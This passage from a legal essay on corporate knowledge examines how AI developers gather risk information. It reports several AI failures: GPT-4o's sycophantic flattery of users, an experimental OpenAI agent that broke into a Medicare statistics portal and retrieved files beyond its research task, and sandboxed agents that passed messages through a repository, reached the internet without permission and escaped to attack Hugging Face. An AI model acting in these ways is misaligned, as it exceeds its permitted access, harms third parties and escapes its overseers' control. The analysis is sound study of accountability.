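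Only two of Beer's five kinds of system matter for the proposal. The first does the organization's work, as tellers do when they pay out cash. The second regulates that work by enforcing everyday rules. No regulator can take in everything that happens, so somebody has to decide what it will ignore. Elliott borrows an example from the economist Dan Davies, in which a thermostat controls the heater in a squirrel's cage. The thermostat only has to distinguish "too hot" from "too cold", and can safely discard any finer detail about the temperature.

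On this view, a company breaks the law when its regulator discards information that the law requires it to use. Elliott would let a judge tell the jury to pool employees' knowledge only when this happens. If the offence is breaking a specific regulation, the court would work out what information a company needs to comply, then ask whether its policies, practices and resources allowed it to gather that information and respond. For a general crime such as fraud, the court would consider how other firms in the industry operate, how often similar offences were missed, and how easily the company could have changed its system to catch them.

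This protects a company from conviction for an isolated mistake. Elliott imagines a tax-preparation firm that files a false return because the one employee who knew about the error was out sick. If the firm had a rule that staff must pass on such information, and normally followed it, a court would not pool what the employees knew. A firm that had the rule but didn't follow it in practice would not be protected.

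Elliott uses the Bank of New England as the main example and argues that its reporting rules were too crude because they recognized only single transactions of more than $10,000. But the bank's 1983 memo also covered multiple transactions, so the written rule was adequate and staff failed to apply it to McDonough. The proposal can still explain the conviction, because it considers how a company carries out its policies as well as what they require, but the bank is a poor example of a regulator not designed to notice the problem.

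The proposal resembles the trial judge's instruction on flagrant organizational indifference and the evidence of "systems and structure" that the appeals court in the SAIC case would have accepted. But both courts treated the company's organization as evidence of a state of mind that the law required. Elliott would instead use pooled knowledge to prove that the company had the information it needed to obey the law and lacked an adequate system for using it.

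That is a clear description of organizational fault, but it does not answer the negligence objection. A company may have an inadequate regulator because of bad intentions, underfunding or an honest mistake, and someone who examines only inputs and outputs cannot always tell which. Elliott acknowledges that broad theories of corporate mens rea strain the wording of federal criminal statutes, and replies that legislators wrote those statutes for human beings. This is a good reason for Congress to create an offence of failing to maintain an adequate system, but a much weaker reason for a court to convict a company under a statute that requires knowledge.

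## How knowledge of risk is spread inside an AI developer

The three-team example is invented, but frontier AI developers do divide their work in much this way. Their safety policies name committees and officers who are supposed to see the different teams' findings together. In two failures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, particular people had more of the important facts than one would expect if these arrangements left knowledge scattered.

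### Who learns what before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through in the spring of 2025.

| Check | What the people running it learn |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | How the model scores on fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality |
| Spot checks | How the model feels to experienced designers who spend a long time using it |
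| Safety evaluations | Whether it helps malicious users do harm, and how it answers questions on subjects such as suicide |
| Frontier-risk tests | Whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Red teaming | What goes wrong when people deliberately look for ways to misuse it |
| A/B tests | Whether a small sample of users likes it |

A bad result in a safety evaluation could stop a launch, while OpenAI used tests for deception mostly to track its progress. It reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new product features. After a launch, other employees learn about problems from user feedback, and security staff learn about them by monitoring the company's own systems.

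Developers have written procedures for bringing together findings about the most severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sends one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different parts of the company. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee. Anthropic has used a similar pair of reports, addressed to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026 it added regular risk reports, meant to explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards relate to one another.

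A reviewer with both of OpenAI's reports would have two of the three facts in the three-team example, but not the tool's shipping date. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by calling for a new review when a significant new feature makes an earlier report out of date. But someone has to recognise that the tool is such a feature, and the product team, which is best placed to raise the question, may not know what the evaluators found.

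California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, adds another way for knowledge of risk to reach a company's leaders. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and must pass their reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter. The law protects reports from employees who believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The junior engineer who attended all three teams' meetings could use this channel, but a member of just one team could not easily do so, because someone who knows only that the filter does not check a certain tool has no reason to think anyone is in danger.

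Boards can also miss much more conspicuous facts, because a committee can review only what somebody brings to it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who had voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Toner was on one side of a bitter dispute, and the launch was in 2022, before the present framework existed.

### Secrecy between teams

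Developers have good reasons to limit what their employees know. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A 2024 report from RAND, a policy institute, recommended that companies reduce the number of people with access to weights. Training methods are also valuable, and employees who leave can take that knowledge with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company limits how many people know about its most important methods.

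The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy out of concern about spying. Under a practice called "information tenting", only staff admitted to a project could learn about its sensitive algorithms or new products. While OpenAI was developing o1, employees could discuss the model in shared offices only with colleagues who had also been admitted to the project.

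This is good evidence that secrecy rules separate teams, but not that anyone overlooked a hazard because of them. The rules could plausibly have that effect, since each of the three teams would have a reason to keep its fact confidential. A test result about a dangerous capability may interest people who want to use that capability. The tool's shipping date is commercially sensitive until the company announces it, and attackers could exploit a gap in the safety filter.

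A company can protect all three facts and still combine them by giving a few trusted reviewers access to every project. The security argument for keeping evaluators away from product plans applies much less to these reviewers, if at all. A developer that says it separated the teams to prevent espionage should therefore be able to name the people who had access to everything. If there were none, the secrecy rules explain why the teams did not talk to each other but not why nobody could compare their findings.

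### The over-flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

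Different people at OpenAI had held different clues before the launch:

- The staff who trained the model had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.
- The staff who ran the offline evaluations had generally good results, and the A/B tests seemed to show that users liked the update.
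- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- Researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the checks before a launch.

Employees had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no pre-launch test measured it.

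This case resembles the three-team example in that OpenAI believes the changes to the training did harm only in combination. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. But the three teams' facts logically imply the hazard, whereas the training staff could not have learned how their changes would interact just by sharing what they knew. They needed someone to test the combined model for sycophancy, which nobody did.

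The testers' doubts reached the people who decided on the launch. OpenAI says they had to choose whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the measured results were positive. They released it, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. In Barry Turner's terms, the mistake was mostly that people missed the importance of a fact they had, and only partly that nobody had assembled the facts.

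OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance are the best evidence that knowledge of the risk was spread across the company. One of them might have guessed what the testers were sensing and suggested a way to measure it. But OpenAI does not report that these researchers had tried the update, so they may have known what to look for without knowing whether the update had the problem. If the company had pooled everything its employees knew on 23 April, it would have had reason to suspect a problem and run another test, but it would not have known that the model was sycophantic.

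OpenAI wrote this account itself, five days after the problem became clear, and uses "we" for everyone from the testers to the people who approved the launch. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether whoever added the thumbs-up signal had heard about the testers' unease. A court would need to know that to decide whether any one person had recognised the risk.

The company's remedies address both parts of the problem. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, so that launch decisions use what the researchers knew. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the metrics look good. The second change would have mattered more in April, because the testers had already raised concerns.

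### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one task was to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

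Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach took place.

| Date | What happened | Who then learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent got into the portal | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
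| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the breach after reviewing old training and test runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws | Nobody in the government yet |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff found the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | The agency's head of information security mentioned "a potential vulnerability" to other technology executives | Some of the agency's executives, in outline |
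| 15 September | The cybersecurity team confirmed that the flaw was real | |
| About 19 September | The news had reached the centre of government, nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials |

For the first 54 days, the breach was recorded in OpenAI's data, but no employee is known to have noticed it. This is more like an automated alert that nobody has read than the three-team example, because no employees held separate pieces of information to put together. OpenAI's staff searched billions of earlier runs for similar behaviour only after July, when other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

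By 12 August, the security team knew that an OpenAI model had broken into a government website. Under respondeat superior, one team member's knowledge would be enough for a court to decide that the company knew, without combining what different employees knew, provided that knowledge also met any further conditions in the particular offence.

OpenAI nevertheless took another 29 days to tell the agency. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting the organizations affected. He said it had learned to give notice even with partial information. OpenAI had already apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). If Kwon's explanation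 is right, people who knew about the breach chose to delay, so the delay is not evidence that OpenAI's knowledge was dispersed.

The dates of the other notices are consistent with that explanation. The same August review found that OpenAI's models had accessed three other Australian bodies' systems or data in June. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, a New South Wales crime statistics office on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The company may have finished investigating these cases at different times. The institute's case was the mildest, because the agents had failed to get past its access controls and the data they downloaded seems to have been public.

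Two statements by OpenAI could indicate that knowledge was divided within the company, though they don't establish it. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, in the public statement that Gibson quotes, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The investigators may have discovered this in between, or somebody at the company may already have known when the people who wrote the email did not.

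Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, recounts that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have heard about it, which would mean the information stopped somewhere between the security team and the chief executive. He may equally have known and chosen to wait. The tabled documents come from the government's side, so they are poor evidence of who at OpenAI told whom.

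They are much better evidence of how knowledge was spread in Canberra. OpenAI's email contained the essential facts, but Services Australia checked that inbox only once a day. If an organization knows whatever is in its records, then Services Australia knew of the breach at 2.42 am on 10 September, before anyone there had read the email, and OpenAI had known since June. Few people would say that Services Australia knew at that point, so it is hard to see why they should say that OpenAI had known since June.

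The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's arrangements, which were designed and tested for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the technical flaw. The review recommended better information-sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Each agency that handled the disclosure email could do its own job properly without anyone asking whether the prime minister should be told.

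### Two warnings before Hugging Face

The break-in that prompted OpenAI's search may be a better example of scattered knowledge. It began in cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the company's technical report on what its staff had seen beforehand. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a software repository as a message board, and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. In July, agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

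If the on-call staff did not know what the other team had seen in May, each group had only part of a worrying pattern. Agents that exchange messages and move through a network are less alarming when everyone assumes they cannot get out. Somebody who also knew that agents had already reached the internet might have stopped the test. But if the on-call staff did know, they had the whole pattern and misjudged it. Sabin's summary does not establish whether they knew. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, which would be needed to decide between the two explanations.

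One remedy in OpenAI's technical report is to centralize the company's incident response. That suggests its managers thought information had been going to too many places, though companies often announce such changes after an accident, whatever its cause. OpenAI also conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The qualification is fair because, as Turner warned, a danger looks much clearer after an accident.

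The OpenAI case differs from the three-team example, in which the evaluation, product and safeguards teams had seen nothing wrong. Even on the reading most favourable to scattered knowledge, each of OpenAI's groups had seen agents doing something they should not have been doing.

### When the clock starts

Several new laws require developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time. The wording differs, but the time usually runs from when the company finds out, so these laws directly raise the question of corporate knowledge.

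| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "learning of the safety incident", or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No fixed starting point, but reports must come "without undue delay" | No fixed limit |
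| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | When developers "become aware of the involvement of their model" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Developers can choose to follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

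None of these rules specifies which employee's awareness counts. "Discovering" is the hardest term to apply to scattered knowledge, because in ordinary English a company has not discovered an incident until somebody there has realised that it happened. If a developer's support staff had heard about an injury and its engineers knew that the model had malfunctioned that day, but nobody had connected the two, the developer could argue that its 15 days had not begun.

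The European code's wording involves two facts, the incident and the model's part in it, which different people may well know. A hospital might tell a developer's sales staff about a cyberattack, while only the security team could see from its records that the developer's model had carried it out. Neither group would be aware of the model's involvement in the incident. Under similar wording in the EU's rule on personal data breaches, European data-protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. This sets the level of certainty required, but someone at the company must still reach it.

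New York's wording is the most favourable to pooling. The 72 hours can start when a developer learns of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it does not hold that belief. If one employee knows half of those facts and a colleague knows the other half, a regulator could argue that the developer has learned all of them and that the 72 hours have begun. The developer would answer that facts are sufficient for a belief only when one person has them all. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing changes to it, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred". A press summary does not settle what a statute means, but a developer would much prefer that version, because a company determines something by reaching a conclusion and has some control over when it does so.

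Legislators could settle the matter in a sentence or two, as American rules on medical privacy show. Under these rules, a health-care organization is treated as having discovered a breach of patients' data on the first day that any member of its workforce, other than the person responsible, knows of it or would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. The test of actual knowledge follows the logic of respondeat superior, so regulators don't have to argue about the employee's rank. The diligence test applies even if nobody knew of the breach, so it covers facts that nobody compared but that reasonable diligence would have brought together.

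For the Medicare breach, the choice of trigger would have made little difference. The table below applies three of the time limits to it from 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI's security team had documented what happened. This is only an illustration, because SB 53 mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and Europe's rules may not apply either. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that those rules may not cover the internal model OpenAI blamed for that attack, and the same doubt would apply to another model the company never meant to release.

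| Time limit | Last day for a report | How late OpenAI's email of 10 September would have been |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 days |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline even if its employees' knowledge were not pooled. Its best defence would have been that it was still establishing the facts, but that would help only under a rule that counts time from when the company reaches a conclusion.

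When a deadline depends on discovery, a company can avoid it by not looking, a drawback familiar from the debate about pooling. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email. By then, according to Information Age, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. Article 55 of the EU Act partly addresses the problem of companies not looking by requiring developers of the most powerful models to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them.

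Australia had no such duty in force, but the official review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including cases where a model misbehaves without a human attacker. According to Ofonagoro's *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026), the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a mandatory scheme. If Parliament passes one in 2027, its drafters will have to decide whether a developer becomes aware of an incident when an engineer sees it, when a manager confirms it, or when a reasonable search would have found it.

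### What investors are told

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so American securities law applies to what it tells investors about the hazards of its models. Alphabet and Meta, which own other leading developers, have been subject to the same law for years. The law treats a company's knowledge in two very different ways, depending on where the statement appears.

Investors who bought shares in a public offering can recover their losses from the company if the document that registered those shares contained an important false statement. They do not have to prove that anyone knew it was false. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Suppose a developer wrote in such a document that its safety filter covered every tool, but its safeguards team knew of one that the filter missed. If the error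 was important to investors, the company would be liable for any losses it caused, even if the people who drafted the document had never spoken to that team.

Investors who sue for fraud over a company's later statements, such as those in quarterly reports or interviews, must prove scienter. The appeals courts disagree about whose state of mind counts, but most look for a culpable individual connected with the statement. A company is usually not liable for staying silent about an unwelcome fact, but it may not leave out something that makes its statements misleading.

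A case against Alphabet shows how courts can treat information about a technical flaw once it reaches the top of a company. In 2018 Google's lawyers sent senior executives a memo about a bug in Google+, a social network, that had let outside developers see private data for about three years. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, let the investors' suit continue. The investors alleged that Alphabet's chief executive, Larry Page, knew of the problem when he signed the reports, and the court attributed his alleged state of mind to the company.

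AI developers' internal reporting channels make it easier for investors to prove in a fraud suit that somebody at the company knew about a risk. A responsible officer who reads the capability and safeguards reports together may have exactly the knowledge that investors need to prove. Without such an officer, the same facts would stay with separate teams, and most courts would not combine them to find fraud. A developer could reduce its risk of fraud suits by letting fewer findings reach its executives. It has less freedom to do this than an ordinary company, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance.

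SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, whether or not the audience is investors. The state does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who believed that the filter covered every tool would have acted in good faith, but the company might still have to explain why nobody had asked the safeguards team.

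## Warnings recorded by software that no employee has read

For 54 days, OpenAI's data contained a record of the Medicare breach that apparently nobody at the company had read. A court could have found that OpenAI knew of the breach then only if it treated whatever was stored on the company's computers as the company's knowledge. A lawsuit over a teenager's death raises the same problem, because OpenAI's software allegedly recorded warnings about him for months.

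### The flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court on 26 August. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) contains detailed figures about what OpenAI's automated moderation software recorded. These are allegations, which no court has yet tested:

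- The software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.
- The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The software correctly identified injuries in photographs he uploaded in March and April.
- It gave the last photograph, which he sent on the morning he died, a self-harm score of 0%.

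The parents allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations but never did, and that it never directed Adam to help or sent his messages to a human reviewer. They imply that no employee saw the flags. They also say that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for signs of growing distress, and that doing so for Adam's "would have revealed textbook warning signs". That wording suggests nobody ran the analysis. If so, OpenAI had hundreds of separate scores, but nobody had concluded, and no program had detected, that Adam was in danger.

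The source of the scores is also uncertain. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the same figures were in the original complaint, which the parents filed before they could have used the lawsuit to get OpenAI's internal records. The parents allege that the software scored the messages as Adam wrote them. But their lawyers may have got the scores later by running his messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool. In that case, the figures would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what was in its logs.

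Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in a court filing on 25 November that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

The case has not reached trial. In January 2026 a judge ordered it to proceed together with similar suits, 13 in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

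Most of the parents' claims do not require proof that OpenAI knew about Adam. The parents argue that ChatGPT was defective, that the company was careless and that it failed to warn users of the risks. The failure-to-warn claim depends more on what OpenAI knew about its product in general. On the day the parents sued, the company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and that it had learned this over time. Some employees therefore knew of this weakness by August 2025, though the statement does not establish that they knew in April. An employee could also know that long conversations weaken the safeguards without knowing that a particular user was in danger.

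### When staff did read the warning

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI staff had reportedly reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT conversations the year before. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says the company first flagged the conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not alert the police.

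The province sued in September 2026, alleging that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province attributes this to OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, a court could treat what the safety team and the executives knew as the company's knowledge under respondeat superior, without considering what was in the software.

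The parties could still dispute how much these people knew. Someone who reads violent conversations in June may recognise a risk without knowing that an attack will follow in February. OpenAI has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

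If a company counts as knowing only what its employees have read, it has a reason not to look at the flags its software raises. But reviewing every flag would be an enormous task. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week.

### Unopened letters

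Commercial law has long had rules for messages that nobody reads. In an English case from the 1970s, the owners of the ship *Brimnes* sent its hirers a telex ending the hire. It reached the hirers' office before the end of the working day, but nobody read it until the next morning. The Court of Appeal ruled that the telex took effect when it arrived, because the owners had done all they could and the hirers were responsible for watching their own machine.

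Under a related rule, constructive notice, the law treats people as if they had been told whatever a proper inquiry would have revealed. Someone who buys a house is normally bound by a mortgage in the public land register, even if they never checked the register. The buyer doesn't actually know about the mortgage. The rule determines who bears the loss when a person fails to check.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have widely adopted, distinguishes notice from knowledge, which it defines as actual knowledge. An organization can have notice of something from the time the employee handling a transaction would have heard of it if the organization had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and reasonably complying with them.

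By analogy, OpenAI would have had notice of the most serious flags if a reasonable company would have routinely sent them to a reviewer. The analogy is imperfect because the owners of the *Brimnes* addressed their telex to people, whereas Adam was writing to a chatbot. Even if a court accepted the analogy, notice would not be enough for an offence that requires knowledge.

### The state of mind of a programmer

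Judges in Singapore had to decide what a company knows when its software acts while nobody is watching. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off its supply of market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 had known it.

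Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered what the programmer had known. It reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so the program could do only what the programmer had set it to do. The main question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that anyone who accepted the program's offer would be doing so by mistake, and had written the program to take advantage of that.

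The programmer did not have to foresee the exact error, since "programmers are not expected to be prophets". The judges would also have counted anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the trades, if that person had let the program continue in order to profit.

This approach did not help Quoine. According to Kingsley Napley, a law firm, the programmer testified that he had set the extreme prices mainly to protect B2C2 from bad trades, and the trial court found that he neither knew nor should have known of the mistake. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four appeal judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances.

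The Singapore judges did not treat anything in the program as B2C2's knowledge. They also discussed a 2007 English case in which a court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued on their behalf, even if the insurers were temporarily unaware of the policies. A company can therefore be bound by what its software does without knowing about it.

In the Raine case, the same approach would look at what the designers of the moderation system knew. They could not have known about Adam in advance, but they may have known that some users would be suicidal and that a flag would neither stop a conversation nor reach a reviewer. The parents allege something similar when they say that OpenAI "chose not to deploy" its tools for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove it, employees had the relevant knowledge, and a court could impute it to the company in the ordinary way.

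Examining developers' intentions is less useful for the chatbot itself. Developers train a language model on examples and do not write out its answers, so their intentions may explain very little about a particular reply. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state counts when a company makes contracts through such software.

### The company's notebook

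A court could treat the software as part of the company's mind instead of looking for a person behind it. Diamantis (2020) argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information stored on their servers.

Diamantis explains in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that respondeat superior has a gap, because an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental states for a court to impute to the company. A company that hands a task to software may therefore escape liability for conduct that would have been a knowing offence if an employee had done it. This gives companies a reason to automate work before testing the software properly. Diamantis would remove that reason by treating a company that uses algorithms in employees' roles as having the same mental states as one that behaves the same way through employees.

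The philosophical support comes from *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

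On this view, as Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, put it, notebooks and smartphones are "candidate parts" of the machinery of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets certain conditions:

- He always has it with him and routinely uses it.
- He can easily get the information out of it.
- He trusts what it says without checking.
- He accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

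Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last condition was necessary. Some critics reject the whole comparison because human memory is not a passive store. A memory often comes to mind without a deliberate search, as when someone planning a journey recalls that a bridge is closed, but a log entry has no effect until a person or program looks it up.

Diamantis's legal proposal can survive this criticism, since it requires only that the law treat companies *as if* they knew. Deciding which human employee to compare the software with is harder. A moderator who had read all 377 of Adam's flagged messages would almost certainly have realised that he was in danger, and the company would have known. But software that scores each message separately is more like 377 moderators who each read one message and never discuss what they read. Treating the software as an employee would then bring back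 the problem of scattered facts.

### A lock, a log and an agent's notes

The conditions for Otto's notebook give different results for different kinds of record. Suppose the AI developer's moderation software detects a dangerous request and automatically locks the user's account. Suppose it detects another but only flags it in a log that nobody reads. And suppose an AI research agent, a program that staff use to search the company's documents, comes across all three teams' notes on Friday, works out the hazard and records it in its own notes, which nobody opens.

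| Condition | Flag that locks the account | Flag in an unread log | Finding in the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routinely used | Yes | No | Only if staff or other programs regularly work from the notes |
| Easy to get at | Yes, no search is needed | Perhaps, if somebody thinks of searching | Perhaps, if somebody thinks of searching |
| Trusted without checking | Yes, the lock follows automatically | No, nobody relies on it | Only if staff normally act on the agent's findings as they stand |
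| Accepted in the past | Staff approved the rule but not this flag | No | No |

The flag that locks the account is the best candidate for something the company knows, and it would also satisfy the functional accounts of group knowledge. But the company knows only that a request met the criteria for a lock, not necessarily what the user was planning. The flag in the unread log does not qualify, because the company does not use or rely on it. If the Raines' allegations are accurate, most of the flags on Adam's messages were of this kind.

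The agent's notes are the hardest case because they contain the conclusion that was missing when the three teams each had one fact. If the release manager starts every review from the notes and normally accepts them, they work much like Otto's notebook. If the agent wrote them during an unrelated task and left them in a temporary folder, they are more like an unopened letter. Many companies will be somewhere in between, because language models make things up and careful staff check their output. Oddly, a company whose staff check everything would be less likely to count as knowing the notes' contents than one whose staff trust the agent blindly.

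The leading restatement of American agency law, published in 2006, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the developer's research agent does not currently count as an employee. In later work, Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as an employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from its work. The research agent would probably meet both conditions, so the company would know of the hazard on Friday even though no person did.

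The reason for imputing human agents' knowledge does not support going that far. Human agents have a duty to tell their employer about important matters, and the employer bears the risk that they will not. Whether an AI agent reports what it finds depends on how the company has set it up. The comparison with an employee is reasonable if the developer told the agent to report hazards and gave it a way to do so, but much weaker if the company used it only to look up documents.

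### If a company knew everything it stored

The obvious objection to treating a company's computers as part of its mind is that the company would then know everything stored on them. Every chat, log and draft would count as knowledge, including the false ones. OpenAI, for example, would know the private troubles of millions of users, and it could reduce its knowledge only by deleting records or no longer looking for signs of danger.

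Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, replies that what matters is how cheaply and reliably a company could establish a fact from its records. A board that could have found a fact in milliseconds has a weaker excuse for not knowing it than one that would have needed archivists to search for months. Perrier gives each way of finding a fact a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost)

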